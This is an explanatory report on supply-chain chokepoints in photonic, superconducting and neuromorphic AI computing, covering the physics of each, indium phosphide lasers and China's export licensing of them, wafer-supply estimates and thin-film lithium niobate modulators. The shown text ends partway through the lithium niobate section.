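# Supply-chain chokepoints in photonic, superconducting and neuromorphic computing

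## What is a supply-chain chokepoint, and what are these three kinds of computer?

A supply-chain chokepoint is an input that a few suppliers control and that buyers would need years to replace. A government with authority over those suppliers can withhold the input or track who receives it. The chips that train and run today's artificial intelligence depend on several such inputs. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to restrict China's access to the most capable AI chips and to the equipment for making them.

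Those controls fit silicon chips built from transistors, above all the graphics processing unit (GPU), which does many simple calculations at once. Engineers are also developing other kinds of computer. A photonic processor does part of its arithmetic with light. Superconducting digital logic runs on circuits without electrical resistance, at about 4 kelvin (−269 °C). A neuromorphic chip borrows features of nervous systems, such as memory placed beside the computing elements. If one of these took over a large share of AI work, control over GPUs would matter less, and it would matter more whether the new machines had chokepoints of their own and who held them.

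### Why governments can control AI chips today

To print the finest patterns on a silicon wafer, chip factories use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which projects light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines, and developing them took decades and billions of dollars. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) traces the supply chain from ASML to TSMC in Taiwan, which uses the machines to manufacture the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. In 2020 TSMC held about 90% of the market for making other companies' chips at the 10-nanometre generation and below, and Samsung held the rest. Another chokepoint is high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and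 Micron in the United States.

Concentration alone would not be enough. Sastry and colleagues point out that large AI computers are also easy to detect, since 20,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs draw more than 25 megawatts. A chip's owner can keep other people from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Officials can also count chips and look up their speeds.

The controls still have gaps. Sastry and colleagues report serious doubts about how well the United States targets and enforces them. They also note that a 7-nanometre chip found in a Huawei phone in 2023 raised concern that the controls were speeding up China's push for independence. Others reply that China began that push well before October 2022.

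A government that controls a chokepoint can use it to watch what passes through or to shut others out. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) studied networks in which most traffic runs through a few hubs. They call the first power the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's prison design, and the second the chokepoint effect. The word "chokepoint" on its own is broader and covers an input that can be used for either. One of their cases is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages for some 11,000 financial institutions. The United States and its allies, if they agreed, could both obtain SWIFT's data and cut a country off from it. With internet traffic, the United States could collect information without anyone's consent but had no domestic institutions for cutting another state out. A state therefore needs both jurisdiction over the hub and laws that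 let officials use it.

For AI hardware, watching might mean keeping the international chip registry that Sastry and colleagues discuss, or requiring cloud companies to report very large training runs. Cutting off means refusing an export licence, which a company needs to ship a listed item abroad.

How far the theory applies to materials is less clear. Banks stay with SWIFT because other banks use it, but a buyer of helium has no such reason to stay with one seller. Farrell and Newman say that commodities with many suppliers probably fall outside their argument. Targets also adapt. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the submarine telegraph cables, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless. Photonic or superconducting computers could similarly turn out to be a way around controls on GPUs.

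### Six tests for a chokepoint

Researchers who study critical minerals have long rated materials by how likely a disruption is and how much it would hurt. Cho, Kop and Lee (2026), in *Strategic governance of quantum supply chains*, adapt that method to quantum technology, with an index built on supply risk, the availability of substitutes and strategic significance. Such an index measures a buyer's exposure. A government looking for leverage over AI also has to know who else buys the input and whether anyone can keep count of it. That makes six questions:

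1. How few suppliers are there? The count has to be at the stage where supply is narrowest, which may be well downstream of the mine. Cho and colleagues cite a report for a NATO-linked group that puts over 90% of high-purity processing for critical quantum components outside the alliance.
2. How hard is substitution? A buyer may switch to another material, redesign the product, or accept a slower one.
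3. How long does a replacement take to build? A second factory may need two years or twenty. Where the input is a by-product of something else, a higher price may bring out very little more of it.
4. Which government has jurisdiction? If suppliers sit in several countries, those countries have to act together.
5. How much of the demand comes from AI? Where AI is a small customer, a control mostly hits other people, and an AI developer can hide among them.
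6. Can anyone count the shipments? A large machine with a serial number is easy to follow. A cylinder of gas is harder, and a software file harder still.

EUV lithography meets most of these criteria. Its only supplier, ASML, would take a very long time to replace and ships only dozens of machines a year, and the Dutch government licenses exports. Substitutes exist in principle. Sastry and colleagues note an argument that factories could make high-end chips without EUV, but with a significant loss of efficiency. EUV does worst on demand, because the same machines print processors for phones and laptops. Controls on finished AI chips are more targeted, since they can exclude most consumer products.

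### How a photonic processor multiplies a matrix

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplying a list of inputs x by a matrix of weights w, the numbers that training adjusts. Each output is a sum of products, yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ. In the simplest photonic design, a laser supplies steady light, and a modulator (a device that writes an electrical signal onto a beam) dims it so that its power represents x. A second modulator lets through a fraction w of that light, leaving a power of w times x. Several such beams, each of a different colour, fall on one detector, whose current is proportional to their total power and so represents the sum. With inputs of 0.5 and 0.8 and weights of 0.6 and 0.25, the beams have powers of 0.3 and 0.2, and the current represents 0.5. For negative weights, the circuit subtracts the current of a second detector.

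Other designs rely on interference. A Mach–Zehnder interferometer splits light between two paths, delays one path by an adjustable phase θ and recombines them. When light enters at one port, a fraction cos²(θ/2) of the power leaves through one output and sin²(θ/2) through the other. A mesh of N(N−1)/2 interferometers, with some extra phase shifters, can perform any lossless (unitary) transformation of N beams. Any matrix M can be factored into UΣV†, where U and V† are unitary and Σ only rescales, so two meshes with a column of attenuators between them can multiply by any matrix, up to an overall scale factor.

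Electronics do nearly everything else, including turning digital numbers into voltages for the modulators and turning the detectors' currents back into digital numbers. The second conversion loses precision because a converter can distinguish only a limited number of levels. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* (2025) describes how the American company dealt with this in its photonic processor. The processor handles numbers in blocks, and the largest value in each block sets a scale factor for the whole block. The chip amplifies the analog sum before conversion and divides the gain out afterwards, which preserves the smallest digits but risks clipping the largest values. The processor ran standard neural networks for images and language with accuracy approaching that of 32-bit digital arithmetic. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 78 watts of electrical power and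 1.6 watts of light, or about 0.8 trillion per watt. Nvidia's ratings for its H100, a GPU from 2022, work out at roughly 1.4 trillion per watt for 16-bit arithmetic. The comparison is rough because the number formats differ, but it doesn't yet show the energy savings that people hope for from light.

Lightmatter's package also contained 50 billion transistors alongside 1 million photonic components, or 50,000 transistors per component. A photonic processor of this type therefore still needs conventional chip factories. It also needs lasers, usually made of indium phosphide, a crystal whose supply is a separate question, as well as modulators made of silicon or thin-film lithium niobate, and detectors, which in silicon photonics commonly use germanium. A specialised foundry has to make the photonic chip from design files that the foundry supplies, and an assembly line has to attach fibres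 and lasers precisely.

### How a Josephson junction carries a bit

A Josephson junction is two superconductors separated by a barrier at most a few nanometres thick. Up to a critical current, electrons cross the barrier in pairs without producing a voltage. If the current briefly exceeds that limit, the junction lets a single quantum of magnetic flux through and produces a voltage pulse lasting a few picoseconds. The area under the pulse, voltage multiplied by time, always equals h/2e, or about 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ volt-seconds, where h is Planck's constant and e is the charge of the electron. Because this area depends only on constants of nature, the pulse makes a good digital signal. A superconducting loop can also serve as memory by holding one flux quantum as a circulating current.

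*Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (2026) describes how the best-known family of circuits, rapid single-flux-quantum logic, computes with such pulses. A pulse within a clock period is a 1 and the absence of a pulse is a 0. Almost every gate stores the pulses that arrive during a period and emits its result at the next tick. Signals that meet at a gate must therefore have passed through the same number of gates, so designers add storage elements to the shorter route to make up the difference. A gate can drive only one other gate, so a signal with four destinations needs three splitters. These storage elements and splitters increase the number of junctions a circuit needs.

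Superconducting circuits are fast and use very little energy. Johnson (2026), of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, lists clock rates above 100 gigahertz for single-flux-quantum circuits and, for a related family, about 10⁻²¹ joules per bit operation. Cooling offsets part of the energy savings. The thermodynamic minimum for moving one joule of heat from 4 kelvin to room temperature at 300 kelvin is 74 joules of work, and real coolers need at least several times that. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reported on a superconducting memory bit that switches with an estimated five times the minimum energy physics allows, and whose million-fold advantage over ordinary chips shrinks considerably when the energy used for cooling is included.

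Superconducting chips need thin films of niobium or niobium titanium nitride, and a factory that can pattern them into junctions. They also need a cryocooler, a closed-cycle machine that reaches 4 kelvin with ordinary helium (helium-4), and wiring that carries data in and out while letting in little heat. Designing them takes software that supports clocked gates and splitters. Snowcap Compute, an American start-up, says existing factories can make its chips on standard 300-millimetre wafers, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. But the company expects key ingredients of its niobium titanium nitride to come from Brazil and Canada, according to The Star's *Snowcap Compute raises $23 million for superconducting AI chips* (2025).

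### How a neuromorphic chip differs from a GPU

A GPU keeps most of a large network's weights in separate memory stacks and fetches them for its arithmetic units at every step. Moving the weights can take as much time and energy as multiplying them, or more. A neuromorphic chip spreads its memory among many small cores, so each core holds the weights it uses and data travel only short distances.

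Many of these chips also communicate in spikes. An artificial neuron keeps a running total V, which leaks away a little at each step and grows by the weights of the inputs that have just fired: V(t+1) = λV(t) + Σⱼ wⱼsⱼ(t), where λ is slightly below 1 and sⱼ is 1 if input j fired and 0 if it did not. When V passes a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and resets. If 3 of its 100 inputs fire, the chip does three additions, while a GPU would normally do all 100 multiplications, 97 of them by zero. The saving depends on the network being inactive most of the time, and today's language models mostly are not. A GPU that serves many users at once also narrows the gap by fetching each weight once for all of them. Lightmatter, a competitor, wrote that neuromorphic and analog methods often lack flexibility and compatibility with existing algorithms, and the equation shows where that difficulty comes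 from.

A digital neuromorphic chip is a silicon chip, so it needs a foundry, design software and packaging. It may not need high-bandwidth memory if the network fits on the chip. Some experimental versions store weights in unusual materials whose resistance changes with use.

### Optical links and quantum computers are something else

Most of the optical hardware in AI data centres does no arithmetic. Optical transceivers turn electrical signals into light and back so that machines can exchange data over fibre, and optical switches route the beams. This hardware is easily confused with photonic computing, partly because the same companies work on both. PsiQuantum, which set out to build a quantum computer from particles of light, has made an eight-port laboratory switch for GPU networks. Downing (2026), in *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch*, compared it with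 Google's mirror-based switches, which have 136 ports. *Salience Labs Wants To Scale Up AI With Silicon Photonics Optical Switch* (Morgan, 2026) describes another optical switch for AI networks. In October 2026, Lightmatter presented optical links and laser modules built into a switch tray and a processor tray (Lightmatter, 2026). The company opened its 2025 account of its photonic processor by saying that the problem to solve today is connecting millions of chips.

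Confusing optical links with photonic processors matters because both use many of the same lasers, modulators and assembly lines, and links use far more of them. A large share of the transceiver market is therefore weak evidence of control over photonic computing, and restrictions on lasers would affect ordinary data centres first.

Superconducting digital logic also has a quantum counterpart, the superconducting quantum computer, which uses Josephson junctions too. In digital logic, a junction switches, and the bit is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit has to stay in a combination of the two, which heat destroys, so the quantum processor is kept at thousandths of a kelvin inside a dilution refrigerator, the chandelier-like apparatus pictured in Quanta Magazine's *Building a Quantum Computer, One Fragile Qubit at a Time* (2026). The refrigerator uses a mixture containing helium-3, a rare isotope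 that a 4-kelvin cooler does not use.

Superconducting digital circuits and quantum processors can share a cryostat. *Integration and Resource Estimation of Cryoelectronics for Superconducting Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computers* (2026) describes arrangements in which the digital circuits help control a quantum processor from a warmer stage, which has more cooling power, while the processor stays at the coldest stage. Even so, shortages of quantum equipment do not necessarily affect superconducting AI chips.

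### How far each kind has come

None of the three had displaced GPUs in large-scale AI by late 2026. The Stuttgart company Q.ANT (2026) announced in November that its newest photonic processor had run a large language model together with an AMD GPU, with the optics computing Fourier transforms in place of an attention layer, the part of the model that relates words to one another. Developers can try Q.ANT's hardware through a pilot with the hosting company IONOS, and commercial systems combining its two latest processors should follow in the second half of 2027. Superconducting logic is further from commercial use. Snowcap planned a first basic chip for the end of 2026, with full systems later. *Imec scales NbTiN superconducting circuits to 30nm* (Adhimi, 2026) reports that imec, a Belgian research centre, reached 3.8 million Josephson junctions per square centimetre in September. That is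 about a hundredth of the density named in the title of *Scaling NbTiN-based ac-powered Josephson digital to 400M devices/cm2* (2023). On December 1 imec and the American start-up Great Sky announced that they would develop proof-of-concept AI chips whose superconducting circuits form analog neural networks and communicate by single photons. These chips would combine features of all three kinds of computer. Neuromorphic chips are already on sale for sensors and other small devices, while the large machines are research instruments. One of these, Hala Point, which Intel announced in April 2024, joins 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and went to Sandia National Laboratories in the United States.

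## Who controls the lasers that photonic computers need?

Silicon can guide, split and modulate light, but it emits light too poorly to make a practical laser. A semiconductor emits light when electrons drop from an upper band of energies to a lower one, and each drop must conserve both energy and momentum. The emitted photon carries away the energy but almost none of the momentum. In indium phosphide (InP), electrons at the bottom of the upper band have the same momentum as the empty places at the top of the lower band, so they can drop straight down and emit a photon. This is called a direct bandgap, and in InP it is about 1.34 electronvolts. Silicon has an indirect bandgap, meaning that the two momenta differ, so an electron can emit light only if a vibration of the crystal takes up the difference at the same instant. That rarely happens, and nearly all the electrons lose their energy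 as heat first.

A photon's wavelength in nanometres is about 1,240 divided by its energy in electronvolts. Pure InP emits at about 925 nanometres, which silicon absorbs. Laser makers therefore use InP mainly as a base and grow thin layers of related alloys on it. These alloys have smaller bandgaps, about 0.95 or 0.80 electronvolts, so they emit at 1,310 or 1,550 nanometres, where both silicon and optical fibre are transparent. The atoms in the alloys have to line up with those in the crystal underneath, and InP has the right spacing.

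Nearly every silicon photonics device in 2026 contains an InP laser, as Takahashi notes in *Shifting supply chains in the era of photonics* (2026). Switching from InP circuits to silicon circuits therefore reduces the InP in each device but doesn't eliminate it.

### From zinc ore to a laser chip

Indium is a by-product of zinc refining, so a higher indium price increases supply only a little unless zinc output also grows. China refined about 760 of the world's 1,100 tonnes of indium in 2025, or 69%, according to US Geological Survey figures in Tom's Hardware's *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material*. News coverage often repeats this figure as though it described indium phosphide (InP), as in the headline of *China has 70% of a material AI needs, IQE's CEO warns* (2026).

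Indium is probably not the tightest part of the supply chain. A 4-inch InP wafer 0.6 millimetres thick weighs about 23 grams and contains 18 grams of indium. At the 2025 American price of $390 per kilogram, that indium is worth $7, while the wafer now sells for about $1,000. A hundred thousand such wafers contain less than 2 tonnes of indium. Crystal growers lose a good deal more than that in sawing and rejected crystals, but countries other than China refined 340 tonnes. Laser makers could outbid flat-screen manufacturers, who use most of the world's indium, without much effect on the cost of a laser. They would still need someone to purify the metal well beyond the ordinary commercial grade.

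Turning indium into a substrate is much harder. Growers first react it with phosphorus to make InP made up of many small crystals. They melt this at about 1,060 °C, under high pressure to keep the phosphorus from boiling off, and let it freeze slowly from a seed into one large crystal. Then they saw the crystal into wafers and polish them. InP is brittle and flaws spread easily, so wafers have stayed small. Takahashi gives 2, 3 and 4 inches as the standard sizes, while silicon factories use 12-inch wafers.

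AXT and Sumitomo Electric make almost 80% of the world's indium phosphide (InP) substrates, and JX Advanced Metals makes about 10%, according to Reuters' *China’s control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout*. Sumitomo and JX are Japanese. AXT has its headquarters in California but makes most of its InP substrates in China, through its subsidiary Beijing Tongmei, so the Chinese government controls whether those substrates can be exported. AXT's Chinese affiliates also refine high-purity indium, supply unprocessed InP and make boron nitride crucibles, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT returns to profit, driven by record quarterly revenue from InP*.

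Sumitomo is less of an alternative supplier than its market share suggests. A person familiar with China's photonic chip industry told Reuters that Sumitomo uses much of its own output.

The next step is epitaxy, the growth of the light-emitting layers on the substrate, a few atoms at a time. Manufacturers usually pass vapours such as trimethylindium over the hot wafer, where the vapours break down and leave their metal behind. IQE in Wales and the Taiwanese companies VPEC and LandMark sell wafers with these layers already grown. Lumentum and Coherent, the two large American laser makers, grow most of their layers in-house. Takahashi attributes this partly to know-how the companies keep to themselves, and partly to InP's past as a low-volume material for telecoms.

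A factory then etches the wafer, adds metal contacts and cuts it into thousands of laser chips. The United States has the stronger position at this stage, because Lumentum and Coherent make most of the world's high-speed lasers for data centres, according to Tom's Hardware. That advantage may be shrinking. Chinese companies such as Casela, in Nanjing, also make InP lasers, and AXT's sales to China's laser industry more than doubled in each of the two quarters to June 2026.

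### Joining the laser to the photonic chip

There are several ways to get laser light onto a photonic chip, and they put the InP in different hands.

The laser can sit in a separate module and send its light through a fibre. Makers of network switches that place optics beside the main chip do this because the chip runs at 80 °C or more and lasers work badly when hot. Some light is lost at every connector. Takahashi estimates that such a laser has to emit about 300 milliwatts or more, compared with some 70 milliwatts for an ordinary silicon photonics laser, and that only a handful of companies can make one with low enough noise. Photonic processors also need steady, strong light, so they would rely on the same few suppliers. Separate modules would be the easiest lasers for a government to count, since each is a replaceable box that can carry a serial number.

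A manufacturer can instead fix a finished laser chip directly to the photonic chip. It can test the laser beforehand, but has to place it to within a fraction of a micrometre. A third method bonds small pieces of InP, with the light-emitting layers already grown, to a silicon wafer and only then etches the lasers. The lithography machine aligns the lasers, but the silicon factory has to accept InP on its production line, and one bad laser can ruin an otherwise good chip. A designer can also build the whole circuit in InP. This removes the join but uses far more of the scarce material, on small wafers with low yields.

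InP will probably have a substitute in the longer term, though Reuters' description of it as a material with no substitute is fair for the next year or two. Gallium arsenide also has a direct bandgap. It normally emits at about 870 nanometres, but manufacturers can reach 1,300 by growing islands of indium arsenide a few nanometres high inside it. These islands, known as quantum dots, trap electrons before they reach flaws in the crystal. Quantum-dot lasers therefore tolerate heat and defects comparatively well, which makes it more practical to grow them directly on silicon, whose atoms are spaced about 4% more closely than gallium arsenide's. The Japanese company QD Laser already sells quantum-dot lasers.

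The main weaknesses of quantum-dot lasers matter less for computing than for communications. They are slower to switch on and off, but most photonic processors leave switching to a separate modulator. They are also hard to make for 1,550 nanometres, but a processor can use 1,310. However, they amplify light less per millimetre than InP lasers do, which makes high power harder to reach. Few factories make them in quantity. Gallium is also under Chinese export control, although China has suspended its ban on sales to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). For now, investment is going into InP instead. Lumentum is converting a gallium arsenide factory in North Carolina to InP, with production due to grow around 2028.

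### China's export licences

In February 2025 China's commerce ministry and customs administration issued Announcement No. 10, which put InP under export control. According to Zhou's *The Material Crunch* (2026), it also covers trimethylindium, triethylindium and related production technology. Both chemicals are raw materials for epitaxy, so the announcement could affect a company that buys its substrates in Japan but these chemicals in China.

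An exporter now needs a licence, and for several months AXT had none. Its InP sales in the second quarter of 2025 were only $3.6 million. Tongmei then received permits in June and August, and sales rose to $13.1 million in the third quarter, mainly because of customers outside China, Semiconductor Today reported. These permits lasted six months and could cover several shipments, according to Statementdog's *AXT Inc (AXTI) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese summary and transcript of AXT's investor call. Approvals then slowed again. AXT's chief executive, Morris Young, said the company received fewer permits in the fourth quarter than it had hoped, according to AllMind's *AXTI Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. North America provided 1% of AXT's revenue in early 2026, down from 6% a year before, and Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s revenue grows 17% in Q1 after greater-than-expected export permits* (2026) linked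 the low share to permit restrictions.

China also restricted indium metal. Its exports of unwrought indium were 72% lower in September 2025 than a year earlier, yet the average American price rose only from about $340 per kilogram to $390 in 2025. Over a longer period, from the start of licensing to mid-2026, the average price of a 6-inch InP wafer rose 250%, from an implied price of about $1,400 to $5,000. The much larger increase in wafer prices is another sign that the bottleneck is in making crystals and wafers.

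The two governments' top trade negotiators discussed the matter in Seoul before the summit between Presidents Trump and Xi on 14 and 15 May 2026. Coherent, which gets most of its substrates from AXT, had warned of an InP shortage earlier that month. Its chief executive, Jim Anderson, joined the American business delegation to China partly to raise the licence delays, three people told Reuters.

China began approving a new batch of exports in late May. The timing suggests that the pressure worked, although the commerce ministry did not answer Reuters' questions. *China's InP export relief falls short, suppliers race to secure 2027 supply* (Han, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who said the relief was limited. In August, *Long-term contracts tie up InP capacity due to data center optics demand* (Liu, 2026) reported a severe shortage even though China had eased some of its controls.

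### How much of the shortage comes from licensing?

AXT's results help to separate the two causes, because the company needs a permit to ship InP abroad but not within China. In late 2025 it could make about $20 million of InP substrates a quarter and had applied for permits for its whole order backlog. It sold $13.1 million in the third quarter of that year and $13.6 million in the first quarter of 2026. About a third of its capacity therefore produced no sales, most likely because it lacked permits.

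In the third quarter of 2026, AXT's InP sales reached $54.3 million, four times the figure a year earlier, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s revenue grows 162% year-on-year to record $73.4m in Q3*. Part of the rise came from higher prices and larger wafers, which helped lift AXT's gross margin from 22% to 56%. But AXT was still rationing supplies to its customers inside China, who don't need a licence. Its order backlog grew in one quarter from over $100 million to more than $500 million. The company already had most of the permits it needed for the fourth quarter, and its delivery times generally exceeded nine months, according to CFi.CN's *AXT磷化铟爆发式增长 光互连核心供应商地位夯实* (2026).

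Casela's contract shows how keen buyers in China were. The company agreed to pay the full $25.4 million for its 2027 wafers before the start of that year, half within 15 business days of signing. It also owes a fee if it takes less than 80% of the agreed quantity, as Semiconductor Today's *Nanjing-based Casela to buy $25.4m of InP wafers from AXT’s Tongmei* reported in June.

Lumentum, a second comparison, has bought most of its substrates from Sumitomo and JX, and Sumitomo told Reuters that China's controls had not affected its production. Even so, in mid-2026 Lumentum was shipping over 30% less than its customers wanted. Its chief executive, Michael Hurlston, said that telecoms companies used to buy lasers in the hundreds, but Nvidia and the large cloud companies were asking for hundreds of millions.

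Licensing can also cause shortages indirectly. Buyers who cannot count on AXT turn to Japanese suppliers, which leaves less for everyone else. LandMark, for example, signed a long-term contract with Sumitomo in April. Uncertainty also encourages stockpiling, which AXT said some of its customers were doing. Wafers that cannot leave China go to Chinese laser makers, and China accounted for more than half of AXT's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. We can't put a percentage on each cause, but licensing seems to explain most of the shortage among AXT's foreign customers until the spring of 2026, and demand seems to explain most of the shortage that remained in the autumn.

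Sources disagree on whether the shortage will last. In April the market research company LightCounting estimated that demand for optical transceivers was about 30% above supply, but it expected the shortages to be over by the end of 2026. It forecast that sales of Ethernet transceivers would grow 65% in 2026, after 82% in 2025 and 93% in 2024. Tom's Hardware reports that Coherent has already moved to larger wafers, which is a good reason for optimism. A 6-inch wafer has over four times the output of a 3-inch one, and the devices cost less than half as much to make. Coherent was also doubling its capacity ahead of schedule.

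In November, the substrate maker AXT said that it was still significantly overbooked and that demand was growing faster than it could add capacity. Lumentum had sold out through 2028. Both companies benefit when investors and customers believe in a shortage, so their statements deserve some caution, but the prepayments are stronger evidence of one. LightCounting may still be right about transceivers. Silicon photonics needs fewer and simpler lasers than older designs, so transceiver supply could catch up while laser makers are still building up their substrate stocks.

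Supply has grown faster than the usual estimate of two to three years for a new plant would suggest. In April AXT planned to reach an indium phosphide capacity of about $35 million a quarter by the end of 2026, MarketBeat reported, and it sold far more than that in the third quarter. Existing producers can add furnaces and improve their yields much sooner than a newcomer can learn to grow the crystals and pass each laser maker's long qualification tests.

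Much of this growth is in China. Tongmei has arranged to raise up to $545 million from investors, chiefly to expand InP capacity, and AXT would still own about 73% of Tongmei, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT raises private equity financing of up to $545m in Tongmei*. Lumentum agreed in July to reserve capacity at AXT until the end of 2031. In November the Texas company Applied Optoelectronics ordered 180,000 4-inch substrates a year for 2027 to 2031 from China's Yunnan Germanium, as Yicai Global's *Yunnan Germanium Soars by Limit After Securing Large Indium Phosphide Order* (2026) reported. Days later Coherent signed a letter of intent to buy 6-inch substrates from another Chinese company over three years for its factories in Switzerland and Sweden. The deal is likely worth at least $601 million, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Optics Technology Pens USD601 Million InP Substrates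 Supply Deal* (2026).

These contracts make the American laser makers more dependent on Chinese permission than they were when licensing began. An individual licence lasts at most a year and a general one at most three, so the five-year order from Applied Optoelectronics will outlast any licence China can grant. After the first year, the quantities depend on which licences China approves. China can therefore reconsider the arrangement repeatedly without announcing a ban.

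A start-up that builds photonic processors may have to compete with Nvidia for lasers. In March 2026 Nvidia invested $2 billion each in Lumentum and Coherent, in deals that included purchase commitments and access to future capacity. The agreement with Coherent covers the high-power, continuous lasers and external laser modules that a photonic processor would need. Nvidia therefore has priority access to these parts over start-ups whose processors would compete with its GPUs.

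### How many wafers would a million photonic processors need?

Lightmatter's photonic processor, described above, used 1.6 watts of light. Supplying that much takes at least 23 lasers of 70 milliwatts each. With 24 per processor, to leave a small margin, a million processors would need 24 million lasers. Six 300-milliwatt lasers could also supply enough light for one processor, but each would be a bigger chip.

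Suppose each laser takes up 0.4 by 1 millimetre of wafer, including the gaps for cutting, the outer 3 millimetres of the wafer are unusable, and half of the lasers work. These values are illustrative, since laser makers rarely publish theirs. Dividing the usable area by 0.4 square millimetres gives the number of lasers, half of which work.

| Wafer diameter | Usable area | Laser chips | Working lasers | Wafers for a million processors |
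|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 inches | 3,870 mm² | 9,700 | 4,800 | 5,000 |
| 4 inches | 6,940 mm² | 17,300 | 8,700 | 2,800 |
| 6 inches | 16,290 mm² | 40,700 | 20,400 | 1,200 |

A 6-inch wafer yields 4.2 times as many lasers as a 3-inch one, which fits what Coherent has told investors about its production lines.

World output of InP substrates is hard to establish, but the capacity and sales of two suppliers give a lower limit. Yunnan Germanium is adding capacity for 300,000 4-inch wafers a year to reach 450,000, so it can now make about 150,000. Applied Optoelectronics will pay it $194 million for the first 180,000 wafers, or about $1,080 each. At that price, AXT's InP sales in the third quarter of 2026 equal about 50,000 wafers, or 200,000 a year. Together, the two companies can therefore supply roughly 350,000 wafers a year, not counting Sumitomo and JX. A million photonic processors would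 take 2,800 wafers, less than 1% of that supply.

That estimate is almost certainly too low. Under the same assumptions, the order from Applied Optoelectronics alone would yield 1.6 billion lasers a year, far more than the hundreds of millions that Hurlston says Nvidia and the cloud companies want. Real lasers must use much more wafer than the table allows, because of larger chips, lower yields or wafers used for testing, and some of the InP goes into detectors and modulators. If each chip were twice as large and only one in ten worked, the million processors would need 28,000 four-inch wafers, or 8% of what the two suppliers can make.

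Nvidia rates its H100 GPU at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 15 times the speed of Lightmatter's processor. Matching a million H100s would therefore take about 42,000 wafers on the first set of assumptions and 420,000 on the second, more than AXT and Yunnan Germanium now supply together. Photonic designers may well find ways to do more arithmetic with each watt of light, but unless they do, photonic computing on the scale of today's GPU fleets would need a large expansion of InP production.

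The price of substrates would hardly be an obstacle. They cost $3 per processor in the first case and $30 in the second. Matching an H100 would take $450 worth, which is still little compared with the tens of thousands of dollars an H100 has cost. A company could pay several times the market price if someone were willing to sell.

A government could use control of InP to slow mass production more easily than to stop a small project, because a few hundred wafers would be enough for thousands of photonic processors and would fit in a van. By withholding licences, China could delay a large American or European programme for a year or more, and longer if Japan could not expand production quickly. The United States and Japan could not do the same to China, which has its own indium, crystal growers and a growing number of laser makers. They could, however, withhold the most powerful lasers for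 as long as Chinese companies cannot make them.

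## Who controls thin-film lithium niobate, and can photonic computers do without it?

In a photonic computer, modulators encode numbers in light from a laser. Telecoms companies have long used modulators made of lithium niobate, a transparent crystal of lithium, niobium and oxygen, to send data over long distances. Thin-film lithium niobate (TFLN) is a layer of the same crystal, less than a micrometre thick, on an insulating wafer. It confines light much more tightly than the bulk crystal, so the electrodes can be closer to the light and the modulator can be shorter and faster.

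An electric field slightly shifts the ions in the crystal, which changes the refractive index n, the factor by which the crystal slows light. This is the Pockels effect. The index changes by Δn = ½n³rE, where E is the field and r measures how strongly the material responds. *Volume manufacturing of thin-film lithium niobate modulators with bandwidth > 110 GHz* (Liu, Zhou and Xiao, 2025) gives r as 30.8 picometres per volt. With n at about 2.14 and 3 volts across a gap of 5 micrometres, the index changes by only 0.00009. Light with a wavelength of 1,550 nanometres has to travel almost 9 millimetres before the field delays it by half a wavelength.

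That half wavelength switches the output of a Mach–Zehnder interferometer from bright to dark, and engineers call the voltage that produces it the half-wave voltage. Applying opposite voltages to the interferometer's two paths halves the required length in principle. In practice, some of the light travels outside the crystal and the field inside it is weaker, so many of these modulators are still about a centimetre long.

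### What lithium niobate does better than silicon

Silicon's crystal structure is too symmetrical for the Pockels effect. A fast silicon modulator instead changes the refractive index by moving electrons and holes (missing electrons) into or out of the light's path. These charges also absorb light, and the time they take to move limits the speed. Commercial silicon modulators typically reach 40 to 60 gigahertz. In 2023 a group at Peking University reached 110 gigahertz in silicon by slowing the light, so the lower commercial speeds are partly due to design.

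Liu and colleagues, at a state optoelectronics centre in Wuhan, made TFLN modulators with a bandwidth above 110 gigahertz and a half-wave voltage of 2.92 volts. Their waveguides lost less than 0.4 decibels, or under 9% of the light, per centimetre. The packaged device had a lower bandwidth of 95 gigahertz and lost 6.5 decibels, so only 22% of the light got through. The joints with the optical fibres caused about 4 of those decibels.

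Much of the speed came from the electrodes and the wafer underneath. The electrical signal travels along the modulator beside the light, and their speeds must match or their effects cancel. Li (2025), in *A Broadband Thin-Film Lithium Niobate Modulator*, matched them by adding serrations and T-shaped stubs to the electrodes, and exceeded 67 gigahertz on a silicon base. Liu and colleagues used a similar method on quartz, which absorbs far less of a high-frequency signal than silicon does.

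A photonic processor gains less from the speed of thin-film lithium niobate modulators than an optical link does, because its converters must also produce and read numbers that fast, and its detectors collect less light for each number at higher speeds. Low loss may matter more, since every 3 decibels saved halves the laser power needed. The Pockels effect changes the phase of light almost without dimming it, which helps make analog arithmetic accurate.

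### From a crystal to a circuit

Crystal growers melt lithium and niobium compounds at about 1,250 °C, slowly pull a crystal out of the melt on a rotating seed, then saw the crystal into wafers and polish them. Larger crystals have a larger boundary with the melt, which is harder to keep stable, according to Peng Liguo of the Shandong company Hengyuan. China Daily's *World's first 12-inch lithium niobate crystal developed in Shandong* (2025) reported that Hengyuan grew a 12-inch crystal in May 2024.

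Making the thin film is harder. The manufacturer fires ions, usually helium, into the wafer. They stop a few hundred nanometres below the surface and damage the crystal there. The manufacturer then presses that surface against a silicon or quartz wafer coated with glass until the two bond. Heating gathers the helium into bubbles, which split the crystal along the damaged layer and leave a thin film on the new wafer. Polishing removes the rough surface, and more heating repairs some of the remaining damage. *Single-Crystal Lithium Niobate Thin Films* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) reports that a film made this way keeps the excellent physical properties of the bulk crystal.

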